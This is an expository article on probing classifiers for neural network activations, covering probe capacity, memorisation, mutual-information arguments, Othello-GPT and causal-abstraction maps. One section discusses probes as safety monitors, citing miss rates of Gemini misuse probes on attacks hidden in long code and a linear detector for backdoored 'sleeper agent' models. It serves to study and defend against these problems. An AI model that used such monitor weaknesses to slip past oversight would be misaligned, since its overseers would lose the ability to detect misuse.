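# Probe capacity and memorisation: how expressive probes learn a task themselves, and why L2 penalties do not reliably stop them

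## What a probe is, and two explanations of a high score

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to predict some property of the network's input. When a probe can tell from a language model's activations whether each word is a noun or a verb, researchers have often concluded that the model represents nouns and verbs. The method spread in the second half of the 2010s, when language models had begun to build their own internal vectors and researchers could not tell what they encoded by inspecting them. But a probe also learns. It trains on thousands of labelled examples, and with enough capacity it can learn the task from those examples and rely very little on what the network represents. The L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, is a common remedy for models that fit their training data too closely, but it has had mixed results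 with probes.

### One vector per word

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its activations. An input's representation at a given layer is this list, treated as a vector $h$ with $d$ entries. Language models usually produce one such vector per word, where "word" can mean a word token, which is one occurrence in a text, or a word type, which is the distinct word that occurs. Smith (2019), in *Contextual Word Representations*, counts thirteen tokens in the sentence "A word token is a word observed in a piece of text", including the full stop, but only eleven types, because *word* and lower-case *a* each occur twice.

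Older methods such as GloVe give each word type a single vector, so *book* has the same vector in *read the book* and in *book a table*. ELMo, a language model from 2018, computes its vectors from the whole sentence, so the two tokens of *book* get different vectors.

Part-of-speech tagging is a good running example because the best-known study of probe capacity used it. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) took sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with a grammatical tag on every token, and ran them through ELMo. They trained a probe to predict each token's tag, one of 45, from only the vector that ELMo's first layer produced for that token. The training set had 39,832 sentences, and the probe's score was the share of tags it predicted correctly on other sentences.

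Training changes the probe's weights but not ELMo's. The score still depends on more than the network. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes it as a function of the network, the network's training data, the probe, and the labelled data used to train the probe.

### The probe and its training

The simplest probe is linear:

$$\text{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

For 45 tags, $A$ is a table of weights with 45 rows and $d$ columns, one row per tag, and $b$ holds 45 constants, one per tag. To score a tag, the probe multiplies each entry of $h$ by the matching weight in that tag's row, then adds up the products and the tag's constant. The softmax function turns the 45 scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the probe predicts the most probable tag. Each entry of $h$ raises or lowers a score by an amount that does not depend on the other entries.

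A multilayer perceptron (MLP) lifts that restriction by putting a hidden layer in between. With one hidden layer, and leaving out the constants, it is

$$\text{softmax}(W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 h))$$

Here $W_1 h$ is a set of weighted sums, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and $W_2$ computes the tag scores from the result. A hidden unit stays at zero until its weighted sum passes a threshold, so it can be trained to respond only when two features of $h$ occur together. This gives the probe a feature that no weighted sum of the entries of $h$ could provide.

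Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid h_i) \;+\; \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $p_\theta(y_i \mid h_i)$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct tag of token $i$. The sum on the left, the cross-entropy loss, grows as the probe gets more confident in wrong answers: a correct tag with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. On the right stands the L2 penalty, which many papers call weight decay. It is the sum of the squared weights times a strength $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. Hewitt and Liang's default was $\lambda = 0$, no penalty at all.

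Capacity is the number of different input-to-label assignments that a probe of a given kind can fit. There are $45^{10}$ ways to assign one of 45 tags to each of ten word types, and a probe that can be trained to reproduce any of them has the maximum capacity for those ten inputs. Nobody counts assignments for a realistic probe, so researchers tend to use the number of parameters instead. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes that detect sabotage and deception, equates capacity with the number of parameters. For a vector of 1,000 entries, a linear tagger has 45,000 weights, and an MLP with 1,000 hidden units has 1,045,000.

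The L2 penalty does not change that count. A probe with 1,000 hidden units still has 1,000 under any finite $\lambda$, and it can still express every function it could before, though larger weights incur a larger penalty. A limit on rank, by contrast, makes some functions impossible to express. The rank of $A$ is the number of independent directions of the representation that the linear probe uses, and with 45 tags it cannot exceed 45. Hewitt and Liang lowered it by writing $A = LR$, where $R$ has a small number $\ell$ of rows and $L$ has $\ell$ columns. At $\ell = 10$, $R$ reduces the vector to ten numbers, and $L$ computes all 45 tag scores from them. The probe then cannot produce a set of scores that needs an eleventh direction, however large its weights.

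### What 97 per cent can mean

Hewitt and Liang's linear probe tagged 97.2 per cent of the held-out tokens correctly, and their MLP with 1,000 hidden units tagged 97.3 per cent correctly. Either of two explanations could account for these high scores. One is that ELMo learned to sort words by part of speech while learning to predict text, and that its vectors encode this in a form the probe can simply read off. The other is that the vectors encode different information, such as which word this is, and that the probe learned from its labelled examples how to map that information to a tag.

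Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a plain-language companion to the paper, uses a toy case to show how what a probe learns can be mistaken for what a network represents. A language has three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and a network represents each word by one of two symbols, with R and S sharing a symbol. A probe on those symbols cannot separate R from S, and its errors correctly show that the network doesn't distinguish them. If the representation also carries the identity of the word, as real vectors probably do, the probe can learn during training which words are R and which are S. Its accuracy then rises, and the results no longer show that the network doesn't distinguish the two.

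Word identity alone is also enough to tag most words correctly in real text. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, trained linear probes on the Penn Treebank and got 97.26 per cent from ELMo's best layer and 90.49 per cent from GloVe. Since GloVe has one vector per word type, the GloVe probe had to give every token of *book* the same tag, as a lookup table from words to tags would. The probe may not have memorised anything, because a GloVe vector may itself reflect a word's usual part of speech. But a score of 90 per cent on this task requires no representation of the sentence around the word.

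Testing on held-out sentences does not rule out memorisation either. It catches a probe that has stored individual tokens, but most words in a new sentence also occurred in the training sentences, so a probe that has stored one tag per word type will still do well. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, took more care over this in their sentence-level tasks. In their test for the tense of the main verb, no target verb form appears in both the training and the test data. Even then, a simple classifier that saw only which words a sentence contained reached 77.7 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing, because the other verbs in a sentence tend to share the main verb's tense.

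*Probing the Latent World* (2026) calls this ambiguity the attribution problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, distinguishes a property that is *encoded in* a representation from one that is merely *computable from* it. Where to draw the line is partly a convention, because even a linear probe computes a weighted sum. In the extreme case the convention doesn't matter, because a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that preserves the whole sentence.

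Stanford NLP's own version of the claim is more modest and testable. A good score shows that the representation has features that predict the property, and that a particular family of functions, trained in a particular way on a particular dataset, can extract them. It also shows that the result carries over to held-out examples and beats a baseline representation. Hewitt and Liang proposed selectivity to measure the probe's own contribution by comparing accuracy on the real task with accuracy on random labels.

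### Why some chose linear probes and others did not

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) justify using linear probes on image classifiers by pointing out that the last layer of such a network is itself a linear classifier. The earlier layers therefore have to produce features that a linear classifier can use, and a linear probe at an intermediate layer measures how far the network has progressed towards this by that point. In ResNet-50, an image network, the probes' error on validation images fell from 94 per cent after the first block of layers to 31 per cent after the last.

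That fall comes from a change in the form of the information about the image. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so information can be lost along the way but never gained. An ideal probe of unlimited capacity would therefore do at least as well on the raw pixels as on the final layer. Its scores would not show how the network had changed the information's form, so detecting that change requires a weak probe.

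Alain and Bengio also had a practical reason for using linear probes. Training one is a convex problem with no inferior local minima, so the score does not depend on the initial weights. Probes with several layers lack this property, and Alain and Bengio thought it premature to use them. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Hewitt and Liang answered that a probe is more like a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials. Alain and Bengio had seen part of this problem. Some layers of the image network Inception v3 have hundreds of thousands of features or more, and Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many features might overfit, which would make its measurements meaningless. For that network, they gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen features.

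Liu and colleagues also used linear probes, to find what is *easily* extracted from a representation. A low score from a linear probe is hard to interpret, because either the information is missing or the probe is too weak to extract it. When they replaced the linear probe on ELMo with an MLP of 1,024 hidden units, the score for spotting grammatical errors rose from 29.37 to 47.45, and the score for naming the constituent three levels above a word in the syntax tree rose from 67.50 to 78.80. The linear probe had clearly missed something, but we can't tell from these scores whether the MLP found it in the vectors or learned to work it out itself. When a linear probe fails, *Excess Separability* (2026) concludes only that the property is not linearly decodable at that point in the network, which is weak evidence that it is absent.

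Conneau and colleagues chose MLPs in case the properties they were studying were encoded non-linearly, and built training sets of 100,000 sentences to support the extra parameters. Some researchers who use MLPs also argue that the choice of probe hardly matters for comparing representations, since larger probes score higher but rank the representations in much the same order. Belinkov calls the evidence for this somewhat anecdotal and notes that the order can reverse when the representations are ranked by selectivity.

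### Evidence and detection

When a probe serves as evidence about what a network represents, a high score that came from the probe's own learning is a false finding. Even a score that did come from the representation leaves open whether the network *uses* the information. Belinkov cites experiments by Elazar and colleagues, who removed properties such as part of speech from a language model's representations. They found that high probe accuracy for a property did not necessarily mean that removing it caused a large drop in the model's own performance.

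Probes are also used as detectors, where it mostly doesn't matter whether a high score is due to the model or the probe. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The activations already exist once the model has read the request, so a probe needs a tiny fraction of the compute that a second language model would need as a monitor. A probe that pieces together "cyberattack" from a dozen correlated features is acceptable as long as it also works on requests unlike those it was trained on.

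That condition is hard to meet. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all the tokens of a prompt missed 13.69 per cent of short attacks and 99.13 per cent of attacks buried in long stretches of code. The probe the team selected for further experiments missed 8.58 per cent of the short attacks and 3.03 per cent of the buried ones, although its training data contained no long prompts. It passes the activations through an MLP, averages over short windows of tokens and takes the highest result, so that the rest of the prompt does not dilute a brief harmful passage. The findings informed the misuse probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

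A detector can also work with very little capacity. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave badly when the prompt contains a trigger. The detector was a single direction in activation space, the difference between the average activations on two small sets of prompts. For instance, both sets could contain a question about doing something dangerous, with the answer "yes" in one set and "no" in the other. The detector separated triggered from normal inputs with an AUROC above 99 per cent, meaning a random triggered input nearly always scored higher than a random normal one.

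Even the right way to train a probe differs between the two uses. Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation loss, which is a sensible way to build an alarm. The activations are identical in all 100 runs, so any difference between the scores comes from the probe.

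## How a probe can compute a property from other information

A probe can score perfectly on a property that the network never computed, even without memorising any items. If the activations contain the information that determines the property, a probe with enough capacity can compute the property itself. Neither its score nor a test on new inputs distinguishes it from a probe that reads the property directly from the activations.

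### An example with two bits

Suppose the activations at some layer consist of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, each either 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. The property to predict is $a$ XOR $b$ ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise.

With two labels, a linear probe comes down to one weighted sum: it predicts 1 when $w_1a + w_2b + c$ is above zero. To get all four inputs right, its weights would have to satisfy

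$$
\begin{aligned}
(0,0):&\quad c \le 0 \qquad & (1,1):&\quad w_1 + w_2 + c \le 0\\
(1,0):&\quad w_1 + c > 0 \qquad & (0,1):&\quad w_2 + c > 0
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the two conditions in the top row gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2c \le 0$. Adding the two in the bottom row gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2c > 0$. These cannot both hold, so no linear probe classifies all four inputs correctly. A linear rule can get at most three right, for instance by predicting 1 whenever either bit is 1. Training doesn't reach even that accuracy, because the cross-entropy loss is lowest when all the weights are zero, and the probe then gives each label a probability of one half on every input.

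An MLP with two hidden units has no such trouble. The first unit computes $\text{ReLU}(a-b)$, which is 1 only when $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0. The second computes $\text{ReLU}(b-a)$, which is 1 only in the reverse case. Their sum is the label:

| $a$ | $b$ | $\text{ReLU}(a-b)$ | $\text{ReLU}(b-a)$ | Sum | $a$ XOR $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
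| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The activations still contain only $a$ and $b$, so the probe itself computes the XOR. Testing on held-out data would not reveal this. If the activations also held a hundred unrelated bits, the same two units would give the right label for combinations that never occurred in training, because the probe has learned the correct rule. A mild L2 penalty wouldn't rule out this solution either, since its weights are all 1 or −1.

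In a second network, the activations hold $a$, $b$ and a third number equal to $a$ XOR $b$, so this network did compute the property. A linear probe gets every input right by putting all its weight on the third number. The MLP gets every input right on both networks, so we cannot tell from its score which network computed the property.

### From two bits to any property

Hewitt and Liang had the general version of this in mind when they warned that an expressive probe can learn any task from a lossless encoding. Write $f$ for the part of the network below the probe, so that an input $x$ has the representation $r = f(x)$. The encoding is lossless when no two inputs share a representation. In that case $f$ has an inverse, and $f^{-1}(r)$ recovers the input. If the property is some function $g$ of the input, then

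$$y = g(f^{-1}(r))$$

leads from the representation to the label. It doesn't matter what $g$ is. It could be a word's part of speech, or whether the sentence contains an odd number of vowels. An MLP with enough hidden units can approximate the combined function as closely as one likes, and with enough labelled examples training may find it.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that decoder-only transformers almost never lose any of the input text, even though they contain many steps that map different inputs to the same output. Transformers are the type of network behind most current language models, and decoder-only ones process text from left to right. The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their representations as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic,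 a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights so small that a random draw has zero probability of landing in it. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can choose weights by hand that give the two prompts different representations. Random initial weights therefore also give them different representations, and training by gradient descent does not move the weights into that set.

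Nikolaou and colleagues also tested this by comparing about five billion pairs of prompts in several language models, and never found two prompts with the same representation. They then recovered the text of prompts from activations, using an algorithm that starts at the first token, runs candidates through the network until one matches the observed activations, and moves on to the next token. On GPT-2 Small, it reconstructed all 100 test prompts without an error, taking 28 seconds on average for 20 tokens.

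The theorem has limits that matter for probing. It does not cover ELMo or BERT, the models in most early probing studies. In a decoder-only model, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes, the vector at a token depends only on the text up to that token. The word *love* therefore has the same vector at the start of "love is blind" and of "love thy neighbour", and no probe on that vector can distinguish the noun from the verb. Different representations can also lie very close together. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the representations of the closest two prompts were 0.001 apart, compared with 0.62 in the last layer. To give such close representations different labels, a probe has to change its output sharply over a tiny distance.

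Still, the theorem rules out missing information as the cause when a probe fails to find a property of the preceding text, as Nikolaou and colleagues point out. It also makes finding such a property in the activations unsurprising, because they contain the information needed to compute every property of that text.

### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, accepted this consequence and concluded that researchers should stop preferring weak probes. They start from a definition. The entropy $H(T)$ measures how uncertain the label $T$ is before one has seen anything, and the conditional entropy $H(T \mid R)$ measures the uncertainty that remains once one knows the representation $R$. The difference is the mutual information:

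$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

In the two-bit example, the label starts with one bit of uncertainty. Knowing both $a$ and $b$ removes that uncertainty, so the activations carry one bit of information about the XOR. If only $a$ is known, the label is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so $a$ alone carries no information about it.

The data-processing inequality is the formal version of the rule that layers can lose information but never gain it: the representations $f(S)$ cannot carry more information about the label than the sentence $S$ does. If $f$ has an inverse, applying that inverse is another step of processing, and the inequality holds for it too:

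$$I(T;S) \;\ge\; I(T;f(S)) \;\ge\; I(T;f^{-1}(f(S))) \;=\; I(T;S)$$

The first and last quantities are the same, so all of them are equal, and the representations contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues assumed without proof that BERT is lossless. They reasoned that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors a network could assign to them, so two sentences are infinitely unlikely to get exactly the same vector.

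Where does the probe come in? Nobody knows the true value of $H(T \mid R)$, but a probe's expected cross-entropy loss on new data is an upper bound for it:

$$\text{loss} = H(T \mid R) + \text{KL}$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. So $H(T)$ minus the loss is a lower bound on the mutual information, and a more accurate probe gives a higher bound. A weak probe underestimates the mutual information, so Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 MLPs of different sizes for every estimate and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. In English, the part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits and the best probe on BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the mutual information was at least about 3.38 bits.

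On this view, the XOR example is not a problem, because the two bits do determine the label, as the MLP shows. Hewitt and Liang asked whether a representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues called this a false dichotomy. They argued that if a probe can learn the task from the representation, the representation already contained the information.

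This is correct as an account of mutual information, and it suits some purposes. Someone who wants to know whether stored activations could leak a user's text should try the strongest probe available, because an attacker would. But most probing studies try to find out what a network has computed, and mutual information cannot show this. It is one bit both for the network that stores only $a$ and $b$ and for the network that also computed the XOR. Mutual information is also the same for a trained language model and an untrained one, because the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues already holds for random initial weights. Pimentel and colleagues themselves drew a similar conclusion, that with perfect probes we would learn about the language and nothing about the representations.

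### Presence and ease of extraction

Users of simple probes want to know how easily a property can be extracted. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this reading of the earlier work and end by recommending that the field study this, so the two camps are closer than the phrase "false dichotomy" suggests. They also need the idea of ease of extraction to explain their own measurements. In Basque, their best probe on BERT had a loss of 0.36 on part-of-speech tags, while the best probe on fastText, an older method that starts from the word type alone, had a loss of 0.29. If BERT is lossless, its vectors cannot contain less information than the word type. The information was harder to extract from BERT's vectors with the 73,000 training tokens available, and mutual information does not measure that difficulty.

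Ease of extraction also matters for the network's own computation. Each neuron in the next layer first takes a weighted sum of the activations, much as a linear probe does. All of those neurons can therefore immediately use a property that a weighted sum can extract, but not one that takes several more layers to compute, even if it is present in the information-theoretic sense. The text-recovery algorithm can reconstruct the whole prompt from the activations, but only by running the network again for one candidate token after another.

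The weak point of this reply is that there is no agreed measure of ease. The number of layers in a probe is not a good measure because, as Pimentel and colleagues point out, a single hidden layer can represent any function on a bounded region if it is wide enough. Calling a property "easy" when a linear probe finds it is more workable, but then the result depends on how the researcher defines the labels, as happened with a network trained on a board game.

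### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT model on 20 million random games. The model saw each game only as a list of moves such as "A4", with no information about the rules or the board, and learned to predict a legal next move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time.

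Li and colleagues then probed the activations for the state of each square: black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4 per cent of the squares wrong at every layer. MLP probes with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong. These results suggested that the model represents the board non-linearly.

The MLP might have reconstructed the board from the list of moves. Li and colleagues tested this with an untrained copy of the model, whose activations also carry information about the moves. On that copy, the MLP had an error rate of 25.4 per cent at its best layer, hardly better than the linear probe's 26.7 per cent at its own best layer. An MLP of this size could not work out the game by itself, at least not from activations in that form, so most of the computation must have happened in the trained network.

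In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda noticed a neuron that responded to one pattern of black and white discs on odd-numbered moves and to the same pattern with the colours swapped on even-numbered moves. This suggested that the model records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. The model has to predict moves for both sides, and the legal moves for black become the legal moves for white if every disc changes colour, so "mine" and "theirs" are more useful categories than black and white. Nanda guessed that the MLP probe had learned to compute a disc's colour from two features, "white is to move" and "this disc belongs to the player to move". The disc is black when exactly one of these is true, so its colour is the XOR of the two.

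That would also explain why the linear probe failed. A direction in activation space that means "black" on one move means "white" on the next, so the two cancel out over a whole game. The size of the failure roughly fits this explanation, since about 53 per cent of squares are empty on average, and a probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would get about 76 per cent right. Nanda also trained a linear probe on only the odd or only the even moves. It was nearly perfect on those moves and worked fairly well on the others once Nanda flipped its output.

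Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then relabelled the squares as mine, yours or empty and trained linear probes on all the moves:

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| MLP | black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

The relabelled linear probe beat the MLP even though it has no hidden layer. The researchers also used it to control the model. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations and checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the change to the activations.

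This is a strong example of why some people distrust expressive probes. The MLP probe did score highly, but its score did not show that the model represented the board non-linearly, because the probe had performed the non-linear step itself. According to Nanda, the researcher Chris Olah had predicted this, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both studies, had expected the model's representation to be non-linear.

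The example also counts against relying on linear probes alone. With the original labels, the linear probe did only slightly better on the trained model than on the untrained one, and a researcher who used only that probe could have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't keep track of the board. Researchers first detected that it does with the MLP probe. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later supported this finding with an unsupervised method. They trained seven language models on the game and report up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board.

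Nanda and colleagues blame the choice of labels and warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents squared distance linearly but distance non-linearly, and Newton's law uses the square. So a linear probe may fail because the researcher chose the wrong variable. Researchers seldom know the right variable beforehand, and an MLP probe that succeeds with the wrong one will not reveal the mistake.

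### Causal tests have the same problem

When changing what a probe has found changes the network's behaviour as predicted, as in the intervention on the Othello board, this is good evidence that the network uses that information, but it may not show how the network represents it. Li and colleagues had also intervened successfully, using their MLP probe. They adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, and the model's predictions changed to match the new board, with 0.12 errors on average. At any given move, changing a disc from black to white also changes it from "mine" to "theirs" or back, so the edit worked under either description and did not show which one the model uses.

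*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that this problem can be much more severe in causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. One task uses sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, for the order in which the names appear. To test the algorithm, the researcher runs the network on one sentence, replaces the part of the activations that supposedly holds the variable with the corresponding part from another sentence, and checks whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange-intervention accuracy.

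The researcher first has to find the relevant part of the activations, using an *alignment map* that converts them into new coordinates, some of which should hold the variable. The researcher makes the swap in those coordinates, then converts back with the map's inverse. Like a probe, the map is learned, and it is trained to make the swaps produce the predicted answers. Most studies allow only linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues also tried invertible neural networks.

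An eight-layer map of this kind had close to perfect accuracy throughout the training of a 410-million-parameter language model, although the model only began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. The map's accuracy was perfect even on randomly initialised models, which cannot do the task. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own ability much more closely. In a second task, on a small MLP, linear maps scored worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network keeps its intermediate results. This difference disappeared with a non-linear map.

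Sutter and colleagues also proved that, if the maps are unrestricted, *any* algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it. Of the proof's several assumptions, the most important for probing is that every layer is lossless, so the proof extends the lossless-encoding argument to interventions. The other main assumption is that each layer can produce every possible output under some setting of its activations. If a layer preserves the whole input and can lead to any answer, a sufficiently complex map can connect the input to the answer in whatever way the algorithm requires.

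The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences, the learned map failed, although the same kind of map had done well on new sentences with familiar names. Testing with new names is therefore a useful check, and stricter than the usual one. It would not flag the two-bit probe, though, because a correct rule works on new inputs whether the model or the probe computes it.

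Sutter and colleagues compare this to the older dispute about probe complexity, which they say was never resolved. They advise using linear maps if there is reason to think the features are linear, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity. Their own results made them lean towards linear representations, but they admit they cannot justify this formally.

Philosophers met a similar problem long before neural networks were common. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe the "triviality arguments" against the idea that a physical system implements a computation whenever some mapping connects their states. Such mappings are too easy to find, so many concluded that only certain mappings should count. Geiger and colleagues think the most promising way to decide which ones is to look at generalisation and prediction.

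*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable the researcher is looking for, and that more expressive maps make this more likely. In one experiment, such a map made the grammatical number of a verb appear to depend on the gender of its subject.

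## How a probe can memorise, even a linear one

Even a probe with no hidden layer can score highly without learning any rule. It learns to recognise which word a vector belongs to and returns the label that word had in the training data.

### A lookup table made of weights

The clearest case is a *one-hot* representation, which has one entry per word type. The vector for *dog* has a 1 in the entry for *dog* and a 0 everywhere else. When a linear probe multiplies its weight table $A$ by this vector, the result is a single column of $A$, so the scores for *dog* are the numbers in that column plus the constants. Training can fill in each column without affecting the others:

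| | *dog* | *eat* | *quickly* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun score | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Verb score | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Adverb score | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The weights now act as a dictionary that maps each word to its tag. If someone swapped the tags of *dog* and *eat* throughout the training data, the probe would learn the wrong tags just as easily.

A language model's vectors have far fewer dimensions than there are word types, and ELMo gives each occurrence of *dog* a slightly different vector. This makes memorising harder, but it is still possible because, as *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) points out, the vectors strongly encode which word they stand for.

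The XOR probe in the previous section learned a rule that also works on combinations of bits that were not in its training data, whereas a lookup table has no output for a word it has not stored.

Pimentel and colleagues asked why anyone should penalise a probe for memorising, since knowing a language partly involves memory, as in word learning. Their point about language is fair, but it doesn't establish whether ELMo or the probe did the memorising.

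### Why new sentences do not expose it

A probe can reuse memorised labels on new sentences because most of the words also appeared in training. With one vector per word type, researchers can avoid this overlap by splitting the vocabulary so that no word appears in both the training and test sets. This is much harder with a contextual model, which needs whole sentences as input. Researchers can score only the new words in the test sentences, but these are mostly rare and do not represent the language well.

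Bisazza and Tump, cited in *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*, found that a probe could predict even a meaningless random feature of words with high accuracy when the same words appeared in both the training and test data.

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, measured how far a plain dictionary gets on two common probing tasks, without using any vectors. In part-of-speech labelling, their program gives each word its most common tag from the training data, and gives unknown words the most common tag overall. In dependency-arc labelling, the task is to name the grammatical relation between two linked words, for example that one is the subject of the other. Here the program looks up the pair of words, and if the pair is new, it falls back on the most common label for one of the two words. Its test accuracy was:

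| Language | Part of speech (%) | Dependency arcs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Basque | 86 | 67 |
| English | 86 | 68 |
| Finnish | 87 | 63 |
| Marathi | 72 | 62 |
| Turkish | 83 | 58 |

On this dataset, a probe that tags 90 per cent of English words correctly would be far ahead of random guessing but only four points ahead of a dictionary. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues concluded that tagging tasks like this are too easy to show what a contextual model adds. They recommended having probes predict the grammatical structure of whole sentences instead, which depends much more on context.

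### How many labels a linear probe can store

A one-hot vector gives the probe a separate column for every word. With ordinary vectors, how much a linear probe can store depends on the number of dimensions. In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out the exact capacity for two labels.

Take $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. There are $2^n$ ways to give each point one of two labels, and a linear classifier can reproduce a labelling if some flat boundary has all the points with one label on one side and all the others on the other side. Cover assumed that the points are in *general position*, meaning that any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. The number of labellings that a boundary through the origin can reproduce is then

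$$C(n,d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{i}$$

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves this by adding one point at a time. Suppose a boundary already separates the first $n$ points correctly. If it can pass through the new point without misclassifying any of the old ones, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to only one. Forcing the boundary through a particular point uses up one dimension, so the first case applies to $C(n,d-1)$ labellings. This gives

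$$C(n+1,d) = C(n,d) + C(n,d-1)$$

and repeating the step from a single point, which has two labellings, leads to the formula.

A probe's constant term lets its boundary avoid the origin, which has the same effect as adding one dimension. The two-bit example has four points in two dimensions, so a probe with a constant term can reproduce $C(4,3) = 2(1+3+3) = 14$ of the 16 labellings. The other two are XOR and its opposite.

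When there are no more points than dimensions, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and $C(n,d)$ equals $2^n$, so every labelling is possible. At $n = 2d$ exactly half of them are. In high dimensions, the change around this point is abrupt. For $d = 4{,}096$, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, Orhan's approximation gives these shares:

| Number of points | Labellings a linear classifier can reproduce |
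|---|---|
| up to 4,096 | all |
| 8,000 | about 98% |
| 8,192 | 50% |
| 8,400 | about 1% |

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on 2,000 labelled prompts, each represented by a 4,096-dimensional vector. If the vectors are in general position, some setting of the weights classifies all 2,000 correctly, whatever the labels are. This is because each prompt sets one equation for the weights, and 2,000 independent equations with 4,096 unknowns always have a solution. The same holds for 45 tags, since each tag has its own row of weights. Perfect training accuracy is not evidence of what the model represents, because the probe could achieve it even if the researcher had chosen the labels by tossing a coin.

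Orhan's proof also shows that, with so many spare dimensions, every labelling of those 2,000 examples has a separating boundary that passes through any given new point, as long as the new point is also in general position. The training labels are therefore compatible with either label for the new point, and the probe's prediction depends on which of the many perfect boundaries training finds.

Held-out accuracy is still informative. If each prompt were given one of two labels at random and no prompt resembled another, a probe could fit the training set perfectly and still get only about half of the test prompts right. Memorisation raises the test score when the memorised items recur in the test set, as words do. The number of points the probe has to fit is then closer to the number of word types than to the number of tokens, provided the tokens of each type lie close together. A probe that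 cannot store every type can still store the frequent ones, which make up most of any text. This helps explain how Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 71.2 per cent accuracy on tags they had assigned to word types at random.

### Are real training sets separable?

Real activations may not be in general position. For example, no probe can separate two inputs that have the same vector but different labels. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore tested separability on language-model activations. They used activations from 28 layers for each of six two-label datasets, such as true and false statements or sarcastic and sincere headlines. On each of the 168 training sets, they trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes, set to penalise errors heavily. It classified every training example correctly in 152 cases (90.5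 per cent). The count ranged from 22 of 28 layers for factual statements about various subjects to all 28 for sarcasm.

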